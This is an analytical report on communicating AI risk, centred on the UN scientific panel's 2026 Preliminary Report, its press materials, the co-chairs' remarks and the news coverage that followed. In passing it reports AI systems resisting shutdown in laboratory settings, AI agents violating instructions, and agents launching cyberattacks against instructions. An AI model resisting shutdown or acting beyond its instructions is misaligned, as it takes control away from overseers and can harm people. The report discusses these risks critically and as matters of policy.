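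Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this argument out formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk (here mostly meaning human extinction) increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws for systems that do not exist yet. The conclusion is that, if all this happens, present harms get less attention.

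Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the increase and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society.

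These objections are reasonable, but they show only that critics have not proved their case. Some of the authors also have a stake in the question. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Carina Prunkl co-wrote the article that introduced the International AI Safety Report's first Key Update.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines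 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second study, the researchers instead asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

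| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The main sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Even after reading about catastrophes, people in the third study considered present harms more likely.

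The article's title is slightly stronger than the evidence, because finding no consistent distraction does not show that there is none. Participants saw a few headlines in one sitting, while real readers may see such stories every week for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a front page or a parliamentary timetable has limited room. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* make people less alert to present ones.

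The experiments also leave out institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the results do not settle whether talk of existential risk affects institutions' agendas, funding or regulatory attention. If a regulator's few AI specialists spend the year on loss of control, they will have less time to work on hiring discrimination, however much the public still cares about it.

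The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped subjects such as bias, which shows how such a trade-off can arise, although the cuts were partly meant to complement the UN Panel. To test the critics' claim properly, researchers would need to track how much funding, staff and parliamentary time several countries give to present harms, and check whether these fell most where politicians talked most about catastrophe.

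### Messages that people find compelling

A warning can make people more worried without making them want to do anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looks for messages that would make them act. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, and the paper is openly a guide to achieving that. The authors take extinction risk seriously but report that it is the least effective thing to talk about, a conclusion that at least goes against the habits of their own side.

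Over two days in October 2025, a US survey of 1,063 people tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about mental health, inequality and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

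This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or contact a politician. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore produce little political action.

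Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, while people chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Messages about existential risk might have done better with different wording, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its presentation.

They give three explanations for its poor result. The first, and least convincing, is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions against 248 studies, 89 of which had messages that mentioned death, and found support for none of the predictions. The theory might still apply to warnings about extinction, which differs from health threats such as lung cancer, but the health research does not support it.

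The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Authors can help by giving the result instead of the rate. "From one hour to 11 hours in two years" is easier to grasp than "doubling every seven months", although both describe the same trend. The third is that people find it hard to connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. Concrete detail may help here, since most readers can picture an attack that shuts down their local hospital's computers more easily than "systemic cyber risk".

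The test also included appeals to consensus. On jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than these appeals. That result may not apply to a panel advising ministers, which mainly offers agreement among many experts. A minister choosing between conflicting advisers has much more reason to care who agrees than someone reading a campaign slogan.

A panel should not use these results to choose its subjects, because it has to follow the evidence, while campaigners can pick whatever moves people. Job losses are the most popular theme here, but the evidence on them is unsettled. If the UN Panel gave them the most urgent wording because people respond to them, its tone would be strongest where its findings are among the least certain.

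### What surveys show about concern and trust

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet when people ranked the problems facing society, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A communications officer could accurately cite this survey to say either that most people are worried about AI or that few see it as a priority.

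In other surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, the answers depend heavily on the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. When the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,200 US workers in 2025 about their own prospects, 32% expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them, and 36% felt hopeful about its use at work. In a Eurobarometer survey reported the same year, over 60% of Europeans had a positive view of AI and robots at work, and 84% said AI needed careful management. The Reuters/Ipsos question was about a specific disaster and the Eurobarometer question about a general attitude. One person could easily agree with both, so these results do not show that Americans fear AI more than Europeans do.

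There is less evidence about whom people trust. In the foundation's survey, 42% believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts on who should manage the risks. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts chose technology companies.

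This is only somewhat encouraging for international bodies. The question was about who should manage AI, and people may want the UN to do that without believing everything a UN panel publishes. The top answer also grouped the UN with treaties and charities, so it's unclear which of them people had in mind. Only 120 of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed replied, so they may not be typical.

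In the same survey, voters rated the risks of AI as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. If that is still true, a panel that accurately conveyed what experts think might leave some members of the public less frightened than before. Authors who use a more urgent tone because they assume the public is complacent could be wrong about many people.

The people most worried about AI may also be the least inclined to listen to an international body. In the foundation's survey, people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this with other research in which poorer people were more distrustful of institutions. They suggest that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. A panel that relies on its official status to persuade such readers could easily fail.

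These figures do not show how many people knew of the *International AI Safety Report*, or whether reading it had changed anyone's mind. The surveys could not have covered the UN Panel's Preliminary Report, because they all took place before the Panel had published anything.

A rise in public concern between surveys would not show that the reports had worked, because companies also release new models and announce layoffs in that time, and newspapers cover scandals. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the Bletchley summit and the widely publicised statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to AI. This timing does not support the idea that official events drive public interest, though it does not prove that the stories caused the searches.

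To test whether a report's summary changes how concerned people are, researchers could show it to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves. This would be better than comparing people who have heard of the report with people who have not, because the first group probably follows the news more closely and might have been more concerned anyway. To measure awareness, researchers could list the UN Panel's report alongside an invented one and ask people which they have heard of. The number who claim to know the invented report would show how far to discount the other answers.

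### The "12 years" deadline

Climate communicators have already tried to create urgency by giving the public a deadline. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. In the scenarios that kept warming to about that level, net carbon dioxide emissions fell about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached zero around 2050. The *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", and many campaigners and politicians shortened this to "12 years left".

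The "12 years" in the slogan comes from subtracting 2018 from 2030, but 2030 was a milestone on the way to zero emissions, not a point after which action would be useless. Damage grows with each fraction of a degree, so a cut in emissions in 2031 would still help. The slogan could also make people too relaxed, because "12 years" might sound like time to spare, while emissions could fall by nearly half by 2030 only if countries started cutting them almost immediately.

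Asayama and colleagues criticised this in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, a 2019 commentary in *Nature Climate Change*. They argued that the IPCC should take responsibility for its report and openly challenge the deadline. That asks a lot of the IPCC, which had not written the slogan. But a correction from the IPCC would have carried more weight than one from anyone else, and its silence let people think the slogan was its own.

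Defenders of the deadline can reply, probably correctly, that it reached people who would never have looked at a table of emissions scenarios. But when the date passes without a visible catastrophe, opponents use that to argue that the scientists were wrong.

AI panels have even less basis for choosing a date than the IPCC, which could calculate how emissions affect temperature. They depend on forecasts of a technology that has repeatedly surprised forecasters. A panel that had used the experts' FrontierMath forecast to set a deadline of 2030 would have given governments about four years too long.

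Dates from a political calendar are safer because they show when a decision is due without implying that scientists know when a disaster will happen. For example, a panel can accurately tell ministers that the next Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, or that a law comes up for review in a certain month.

### When urgent wording is warranted

Urgent wording is justified when authors can name a decision that someone is able to make and explain why delaying it would be harmful. Delay is harmful if the damage would be hard to undo, or if preparations would take longer than the warning people are likely to get. The damage does not have to be probable.

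On jobs, for example, the evidence does not settle whether mass unemployment is coming, so a panel cannot honestly say that it is. The panel can still write: "If countries do not record how hiring changes in 2027, they will find it difficult to reconstruct the figures later." This warning is urgent because the chance to collect the data will pass, and it holds whichever economists turn out to be right. Collecting the data is also cheap, and a government can stop if nothing happens. A panel would need much stronger evidence to use the same tone about an expensive measure that is hard to reverse.

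The February report says that managing the risk of losing control of AI could take a lot of preparation. This supports urgent wording about developing and testing methods of control, but not wording that implies an AI system is about to escape. An author could write, "Reliable methods may take years to develop, and nobody knows whether more capable systems will arrive first."

Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning should describe what is known about the remedy alongside the danger. This will probably make the warning more effective and more useful if there is good evidence that a measure works. A panel has to admit when the evidence is poor, even though this may weaken the message, because a minister who spends money on an untested measure needs to know that it is untested.

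An urgent statement should also include what would make it no longer true. If it depends on the length of software tasks that AI can complete continuing to double, the authors should say so and name a date when they will check. Readers can then see a later change of tone as a response to new evidence rather than a retreat.

Some findings will not meet these conditions. A single laboratory result may be important but require no decision this year. A panel can report it calmly, say what further tests would help, and leave broader appeals to politicians and officials such as Guterres.

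## Writing the summary and running the launch

On 1 July 2026 the UN released the Preliminary Report with an executive summary, a press release, a message from the two co-chairs and a speech by Secretary-General António Guterres. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, then took questions from reporters. The press conference lasted an hour, according to UN Web TV's *Launch of the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Forty people had agreed on the summary, but the other texts contain individuals' own words, and some of those individuals had no part in writing the report. Several of their statements go further than the report.

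| Where | Who, and in what capacity | Statement | Closest passage in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | A chapter on AI agents mentions "a potential for catastrophic harm" |
| Press release | Bengio, as co-chair | Science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm | There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions |
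| Press release | Ressa, as co-chair | The risks, including those "to our species", are "too high" | Nothing on extinction or on how much risk is acceptable |
| Press release | Guterres, as Secretary-General | The report's message is that "the cost of waiting is rising" | Governments face "increasingly urgent decisions" |
| Press release | Amandeep Singh Gill, as UN technology envoy | The realities are "independently verified" | The Panel reviewed research by others |
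| Co-chairs' message | Bengio and Ressa, personally | The size of the risks is "grossly underestimated" | No comparison of actual and perceived risk |
| Opening speech | Guterres, as Secretary-General | "Do not wait" | None, as this is his own advice |

### The summary's promise of balance

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI opens its summary by promising a "balanced" analysis, meaning one "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition is sensible because it requires fair treatment of the evidence, not equal amounts of good and bad news. The Panel mostly keeps its promise. Before turning to the risks, it describes benefits such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and limitations such as AI's trouble with complex projects.

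The sentence about catastrophic outcomes is the summary's strongest warning. "May" is the right verb, given how much experts disagree, but the Panel never defines a catastrophe. Its first example is novices using AI for malicious purposes ranging from fraud to biotechnology. A wave of fraud and an engineered pandemic are very different disasters, and the Panel calls the extent of the pandemic risk "poorly understood" in its list of evidence gaps. Readers and the people who write the press release have to decide for themselves what counts as catastrophic.

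The three-page summary also leaves out the evidence gaps. It doesn't mention that the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions about jobs or productivity, or that research on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings. The second omission is serious in a UN document, since most of the governments that receive it are responsible for people in other settings.

### Four quotations in a press release

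The release from the United Nations (2026) quotes the two co-chairs and two UN officials. Bengio's quotation is close to the report, but where the Panel writes that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, he says that nobody can guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both statements are true, but Bengio's is less informative than it sounds. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either, but they can estimate the chance that it will. The Panel describes methods for evaluating AI as "underdeveloped", so a more useful quotation would have been "We do not yet have reliable ways to measure how dangerous these systems are."

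Ressa's quotation has weaker support. She says that on the current trajectory humanity "will fail to realize the gains" that AI promises, while the Panel writes only that the gains are not automatic. Her phrase "too high" is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, which is a preference rather than a scientific finding by the distinction Bengio drew at the launch.

The phrase "to our species" is the hardest to justify. Ressa could reply that extinction is one kind of catastrophic outcome, and that the Panel mentions systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". But the members agreed to the word "catastrophic", and some might have refused to sign a sentence about human survival. When a co-chair uses such a phrase in the Panel's own press release, readers will assume that the other members agree.

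A passing mention of the human species, with no explanation of how likely the danger is or how it might arise, is best avoided because it encourages a kind of debate that Ressa herself later criticised. In September, as The Straits Times reported, she complained that people talk about AI risk as if it were "either existential" or unimportant, when the truth is "far more nuanced".

Gill makes a different kind of error. His main point, that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, is one of the best-supported claims in the release, but he calls these realities "independently verified". The Panel only reviewed other people's research and had not yet consulted widely with outside experts, so "independently reviewed" would have been accurate.

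The unsigned parts of the release need checking too. According to its first sentence, the Panel warns that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI, and the Panel repeats this on its web page as the "central warning". In the report, the Panel writes that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace". "Cannot" implies that governments need something entirely new, but the Panel ends its main chapter on the evidence by stating that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. The first sentence of the release may refer only to technical safeguards, about which the Panel is more pessimistic, but a minister would have no way of knowing that.

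The release also calls the report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Whether this is true depends on what "global" means. The *International AI Safety Report* had already appeared in two full editions, but only about 30 countries had nominated advisers to it, whereas the General Assembly created the Panel. Bengio leads both groups, and the Panel cites the February report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma, so an official who finds the same claim in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations.

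### The co-chairs' personal message

The press release directs readers to "a personal message" from Bengio and Ressa. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, quotes several passages from the message in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. In them, the co-chairs write that the race for competitive advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". They say AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination" and that the sovereignty of most nations is at stake.

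The co-chairs would need to know how large the risks are and how large people believe them to be to support "grossly underestimated". The report establishes neither. The claim also depends on whose estimates they mean. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, US voters rated AI's risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. The co-chairs may have been thinking of governments or investors, but they don't name anyone in the quoted passage.

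Their claims about power have a firmer basis. The Panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It is fair to conclude that a few companies and governments are making very important decisions. The co-chairs go further when they write that concentrated capability "is becoming" concentrated political power. In the summary, the Panel describes only a possibility, that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture".

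A personal message is useful because it lets the co-chairs say what they believe without making 38 colleagues sign it, and the label "personal" makes clear that the views are their own. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the message on the report's web page, among the official resources, under a title that omits the word "personal". A reader arriving from a search engine could easily mistake it for a Panel document.

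The co-chairs also had trouble keeping the two texts separate. In the United Nations transcript of the press conference, Ressa tells a reporter that "the report's framing" is that concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power. These are almost exactly the words of the personal message, which the co-chairs had published hours earlier on their own behalf, so she was presenting their view as a finding of the Panel.

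Bengio's spoken remarks were more careful than the written message, though people usually expect the reverse because there is time to edit writing. He told reporters that if AI keeps improving at an exponential rate, the economic and military power it brings "becomes a tool of domination if we're not careful". The sentence in the message leaves out both conditions.

Governments probably influenced the choice of subject. The General Assembly had held an informal meeting with the co-chairs, which the United Nations also transcribed, and the Panel gives such briefings up to twice a year. Bengio said that when the co-chairs met the Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about sovereignty and the concentration of power. Those questions are a good reason to discuss the subject prominently, but they do not justify changing "could" to "is".

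### What Guterres did well

The Secretary-General is free to advise governments, and in his speech he made clear that the advice was his own. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he offered to "draw a single lesson" from the report, which was that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He then told governments not to wait, calling this "my message to governments". He left, "in full respect for the Panel's independence", before the co-chairs presented the findings.

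This worked because Guterres used the first person and because reporters could see him leave. His quotation in the press release is less clear because it presents "the cost of waiting is rising" as the report's message, although the Panel neither measures that cost nor shows that it is rising. He could easily have said "I believe the cost of waiting is rising" to show that the claim was his own.

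He also told reporters that "the science is here" and that "we can no longer say we did not know". Ressa repeated the second phrase twice in her first minute and described the report as the moment when the world lost that excuse. This is fair for some subjects, such as AI-generated sexual abuse images, where nobody can now claim ignorance. But the Panel lists seven areas in which it does not know enough to draw confident conclusions, so a government could honestly say that it did not know what AI would do to employment. Ressa added that the report is honest about what the Panel does not know, but the slogan is much easier to remember than that caveat.

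A few days later, at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres told delegates that "the science carries three warnings", according to a United Nations text of the speech. The Panel does not organise its report around three warnings. A speaker has to select, and an audience will probably remember no more than three points, but he could have made clear that the selection was his by saying "I take three warnings from the science".

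### An hour of questions

Live answers are harder to control than a press release, and the co-chairs handled some of them well. Ressa said that systems had resisted being shut down "in laboratory settings", a condition missing from Bengio's quotation in the release. When a reporter asked about urgency, Bengio began with the uncertainty. He described one plausible future, in which AI speeds up its own development, and said his role was "to raise a warning" that this could happen and that societies were not ready. This warning fits the Panel's rule against recommendations because it describes what could happen and how prepared societies are, without telling anyone what to do.

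Ressa was least careful about disinformation, the subject she knows best after years of investigating it in the Philippines. She told reporters that societies that lose facts also lose truth, trust and finally democracy, then added, "That is not speculation. It is in the report with the evidence attached." The report contains evidence that AI can produce persuasive falsehoods cheaply. But it includes this chain of events in its list of gaps, and the Panel writes that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood".

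In another answer, Ressa said that 74% of the world now lives under autocratic rule and that more than two US news organisations close every week. She attributed the second figure to Northwestern University but gave no source for the first. Neither figure is in the report, but between them she told the reporter, "let me point you to what the report actually says". A journalist taking notes would have had to work out which parts of the answer came from the Panel, which from Northwestern and which from Ressa.

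When Ressa appeared to recommend that governments regulate the design of AI systems instead of moderating content, she was quoting the report almost word for word. The Panel calls this "the most urgent governance shift required", and elsewhere writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action". A spokesperson cannot fix such sentences at a press conference, so the authors have to find them in the draft and rewrite them as options, with the evidence for each.

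The rule also led the co-chairs to hint. When a reporter from India's Economic Times asked how India was placed, Bengio went on to say that countries that do not own the most advanced models had no chance of managing the challenge individually, and that he would let the reporter "jump to your own conclusions" about the other options. He clearly meant international cooperation. A plain list of options, such as pooling computing power or sharing the work of testing, would have been more informative than the hint and no more prescriptive.

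### Chairs who also campaign

Both co-chairs had taken public positions on AI before the Panel existed. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, as Democracy Now! noted in an interview with him. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published a declaration on AI that lists both Bengio and Ressa.

Choosing well-known campaigners as chairs has advantages. A Turing Award winner and a Nobel laureate can attract a roomful of reporters, which an obscure professor probably could not. Their opinions are also public, so readers can take them into account, which would be harder with a chair who kept equally strong views private. The Panel's members also knew what these two stood for when they elected them.

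The disadvantage is that audiences have to guess which role the person is speaking in. For example, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. He is entitled to make these policy recommendations as a scientist, but in the published speech he does not mention the Panel or state in what capacity he was speaking.

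Reporters therefore had to choose a title for Bengio. The Reuters story in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, introduces him as co-chair of the Panel and then quotes his statement that the dangers are "real and imminent". This was a reasonable choice, because it was his most relevant title for a story about the UN. When he spoke to the Council a year earlier, before the Panel had any members, the United Nations meeting summary identified him by his university post and his position at LawZero, the non-profit he founded. His new title gives his opinions more authority, even when the Panel has not endorsed them.

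The Panel's evidence does not yet support Bengio's advice on licensing. In July the Panel wrote that evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice "remains thin". Licensing may still be a good idea, and governments often have to act before such evidence exists, but a minister should know that Bengio, not the Panel, is making the case for it.

The speech also fits awkwardly with what Bengio had told reporters two days earlier, on 21 September. He had warned against "shouting very loudly", since other people can shout too, and wanted the public to distinguish between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate. In the Security Council he said that AI agents had launched cyberattacks against instructions, which is documented, and that the dangers were imminent, which is an extrapolation. He acknowledged in the next sentence that the future is "uncertain and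 debated", but the word that appeared in the news story was "imminent".

In July, Ressa separated the roles by saying she was speaking "not as a panel chair" before she gave her advice. The remark took about three seconds and made clear to listeners that the advice did not come from the Panel.

She did not say when she had resumed her role as chair, though, so listeners had to assume she had done so by the next question. A short video clip or one-line quotation could also easily leave the remark out. For anything longer than a single answer, it would be safer to hold a separate event, or at least to begin with a disclaimer that the press office also prints above the text. Bengio, for example, could have begun in the Security Council by saying, "I speak for myself today, and not for the UN's scientific panel."

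The UN's own news coverage can blur the difference between the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Before the Geneva meeting, UN News interviewed the co-chairs of both and introduced all four as people discussing AI's benefits, its risks and the need for agreement. The introduction did not explain that the Panel's co-chairs are there to report evidence and the Dialogue's co-chairs to bring governments together.

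Another remedy is to let more members speak. The press release offered interviews with members and noted that over 30 of them would be in Geneva, but it quoted only the co-chairs. Ressa told reporters that she had learned a lot about the economic evidence from an economist on the Panel in Singapore, evidently Leslie Teo. Teo could have answered the Reuters question about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. If several members spoke, the public would see a panel of 40 people instead of two famous ones, and would be less likely to mistake the co-chairs' opinions for the whole Panel's.

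### The February launch

The second *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi that month. Readers could choose a three-page executive summary, a longer summary for policymakers or the full report. The UN Panel had no mid-length version, so anyone who wanted more than three pages had to turn to a 46-page report.

The ten-page middle document is useful because ministers usually ask an adviser to check the evidence, and the adviser may have only an hour. Nobody can read the full report in an hour, and three pages are too few to include the conditions attached to each finding. In ten pages, the Panel could have included its seven evidence gaps, the dates of its main figures and the points on which members disagreed.

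Ministers contributed forewords to the February report that stressed AI adoption and economic growth. These are the ministers' own opinions, and a signed foreword makes that clearer than a quotation in a press release does. But the forewords are in the same publication as the science, and anyone reading from the beginning would see the politicians' hopes before the findings. Guterres gave his message in a speech instead of in the report, which is a better arrangement.

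The political message changed between the two launches. In February, ministers who want their economies to benefit from AI wrote about growth, and in July the head of an organisation that exists to promote cooperation asked for joint action. This change in tone came mostly from the sponsors. Bengio led both groups of scientists, and they largely agree about the risks, but someone who read only the political messages might conclude that scientists had become much more worried in five months. A government that wants to know whether the science has changed should therefore compare the two executive summaries and ignore the political messages.

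### Languages and plain language

On release day, the Panel offered its summary in six languages but its full report, which lists the evidence gaps, only in English and French. People who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish could therefore read the warnings but not the list of gaps. The Geneva meeting began five days later. Many diplomats read English, but not all the experts they might have consulted at home do.

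A government could use AI to translate the rest. The Panel reports that AI performs very well in English and a handful of other widely used languages, so it would probably translate well enough into Spanish or Chinese, provided someone checked the figures and the wording of uncertain claims. It would be risky for many other languages, which also had no official summary. The Panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

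The UN could translate one page into hundreds of languages, but not 46 pages. If it can add only one thing to the six summaries, a translated list of the evidence gaps would do more good than a translated press release. If the UN plans to add languages to a page later, the page should show the date they will be available, so that people who visit on the first day know to come back.

Translation does not help readers who find the subject itself difficult. For them the UN published an explainer, *AI explained*, which appears on UN India's website. Its opening is plain and well written, with short sentences and examples of AI's progress that people can picture, such as writing computer code or helping scientists discover medicines. The explainer's statement that safety rules are struggling to keep pace matches the report, and is closer to it than the press release's statement that they "cannot."

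The full title, *AI explained: Why the world needs to act now*, is less faithful to the report. The report makes no recommendations, so the headline of its explainer should not make one. "What a UN panel found about AI" would be duller but accurate.

The writers also say the report warns that the window for effective global governance is open "but may not stay that way for long". The Panel writes that the window for shared evidence standards and coordinated oversight "remains open", but it does not estimate for how long. The warning that the window may soon close is the writers' own inference, though a reasonable one, since the Panel also warns that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. They could have written, just as simply, "Countries still have time to agree on how to test and oversee AI, but nobody knows how much."

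### A check before release

Most of these problems were small enough to fix in an afternoon before publication. Fixing them afterwards is much harder, as the office behind the February report may have found when it amended its press release two days late.

The press office should begin by noting, next to each sentence of each quotation, the page of the report that supports it. Bengio's sentence about guarantees would get a page number and perhaps a small correction. Ressa's "to our species" would have no supporting page, so she could remove the phrase, replace it with the summary's "catastrophic outcomes" or move it to the personal message. The same check would have caught "independently verified" and "cannot keep pace". Someone other than the speakers should do this, ideally a Panel member who found the draft report too alarming and one who found it too mild, working together.

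Next, the office should separate the roles. The Panel's press release would quote only Panel members, and only on the findings, while the Secretary-General and the technology envoy would issue their own statement. Any personal message would have the word "personal" in its title and appear on its own page. Before the press conference, the co-chairs would agree on one sentence to signal that they are speaking outside their role and another to signal that they are returning to it.

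The main limitation belongs in the opening paragraphs, because many journalists will use little else. For the Preliminary Report, the release could have begun like this:

"Forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published a preliminary assessment of AI today. They find that AI is improving faster than the methods for testing and controlling it. They wrote the report in about a month and a half and have not yet consulted widely outside their panel. They cannot yet say how AI will affect jobs overall."

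## Following the claims into the news

Some journalists covered the Preliminary Report before its co-chairs had spoken to the press. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI scheduled the launch for 11 a.m. New York time on 1 July 2026. The technology site Engadget published Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026) three hours before that, and Pakistan's Express Tribune posted Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) about half an hour before the launch. Both stories relied on texts prepared in advance, so nothing Bengio or Ressa told reporters that day could have improved them.

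About twenty news stories, most in English and several copied from the same agency text, are enough to show how claims changed on the way to the public, but not how often such changes happen.

### Two accounts from one agency

Reuters supplied newspapers with two accounts of the same document. The Express Tribune used one in which the Panel warns that there are "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". Hong Kong's The Standard printed the other, which opens with "huge potential benefits" and "big risks".

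The first account attributes Bengio's statement to the Panel. The Panel's 40 members had agreed on a narrower claim, that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Reuters named Bengio as the speaker in the second account. It also kept the Panel's finding that "most countries" lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, which the first account weakened to "many".

The second account, from Reuters, also has faults. The Panel wrote that *reliable* methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, but Reuters wrote that few methods are available. Reuters also cut the words "the shared reality required for" from a quotation about false information without marking the omission. The Panel had described AI weakening the shared reality that public trust depends on, while in the shortened version AI weakens trust directly.

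At least four newspapers, in Pakistan, Singapore, India and Israel, ran the first account, which makes a mistake about the speaker in its first sentence. The Reuters headline in India's Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, is fair, because the Panel did write that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

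The strangest version is The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. The Panel lists faster scientific discovery among AI's benefits, so someone probably misread Bengio's remark about what "science currently cannot guarantee". People who open the article see an accurate headline about AI outpacing scientific understanding. The wrong headline remains in the page's title and in the data that many sites use to preview a link, although the data for X is accurate. The newspaper updated the article 16 minutes after publishing it, so an editor may have corrected the headline without realising the page stored it in several places.

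### Errors that began at the UN

Several mistakes started with the UN's own news service. UN News' launch-day story, *‘The science is here’* (2026), listed among the Panel's warnings that AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks", but left out the condition that begins the Panel's sentence, "If this rate of improvement continues".

The financial news agency dpa-AFX then repeated the unconditional version word for word in *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The words "too high" in the headline are Ressa's, from the press release, but the story itself doesn't mention her or use the phrase, so readers would naturally take her judgement for a finding of the study.

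Another claim became more urgent as it was repeated. The Panel wrote that the window for shared evidence standards and coordinated oversight "remains open". *AI explained*, the UN News explainer, added that it "may not stay that way for long". WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, reprinted that sentence almost unchanged in *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The Next Web wrote in the headline of *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) that the window "is closing". Each change was small and defensible, but within a day the message had shifted from governments still having time to time running out.

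The explainer also misled Moon, who quoted the Panel as saying that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad". Those words were a UN News writer's summary of the Panel's position.

The clearest misattribution is also the UN's. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026) presents UN News interviews with the co-chairs of the Panel and of the Global Dialogue. It prints Guterres's quotation from the press release as one of Ressa's answers, including his claim that "the cost of waiting is rising". Ressa may well agree with it, but the error attributes a politician's argument to someone who is supposed to report evidence.

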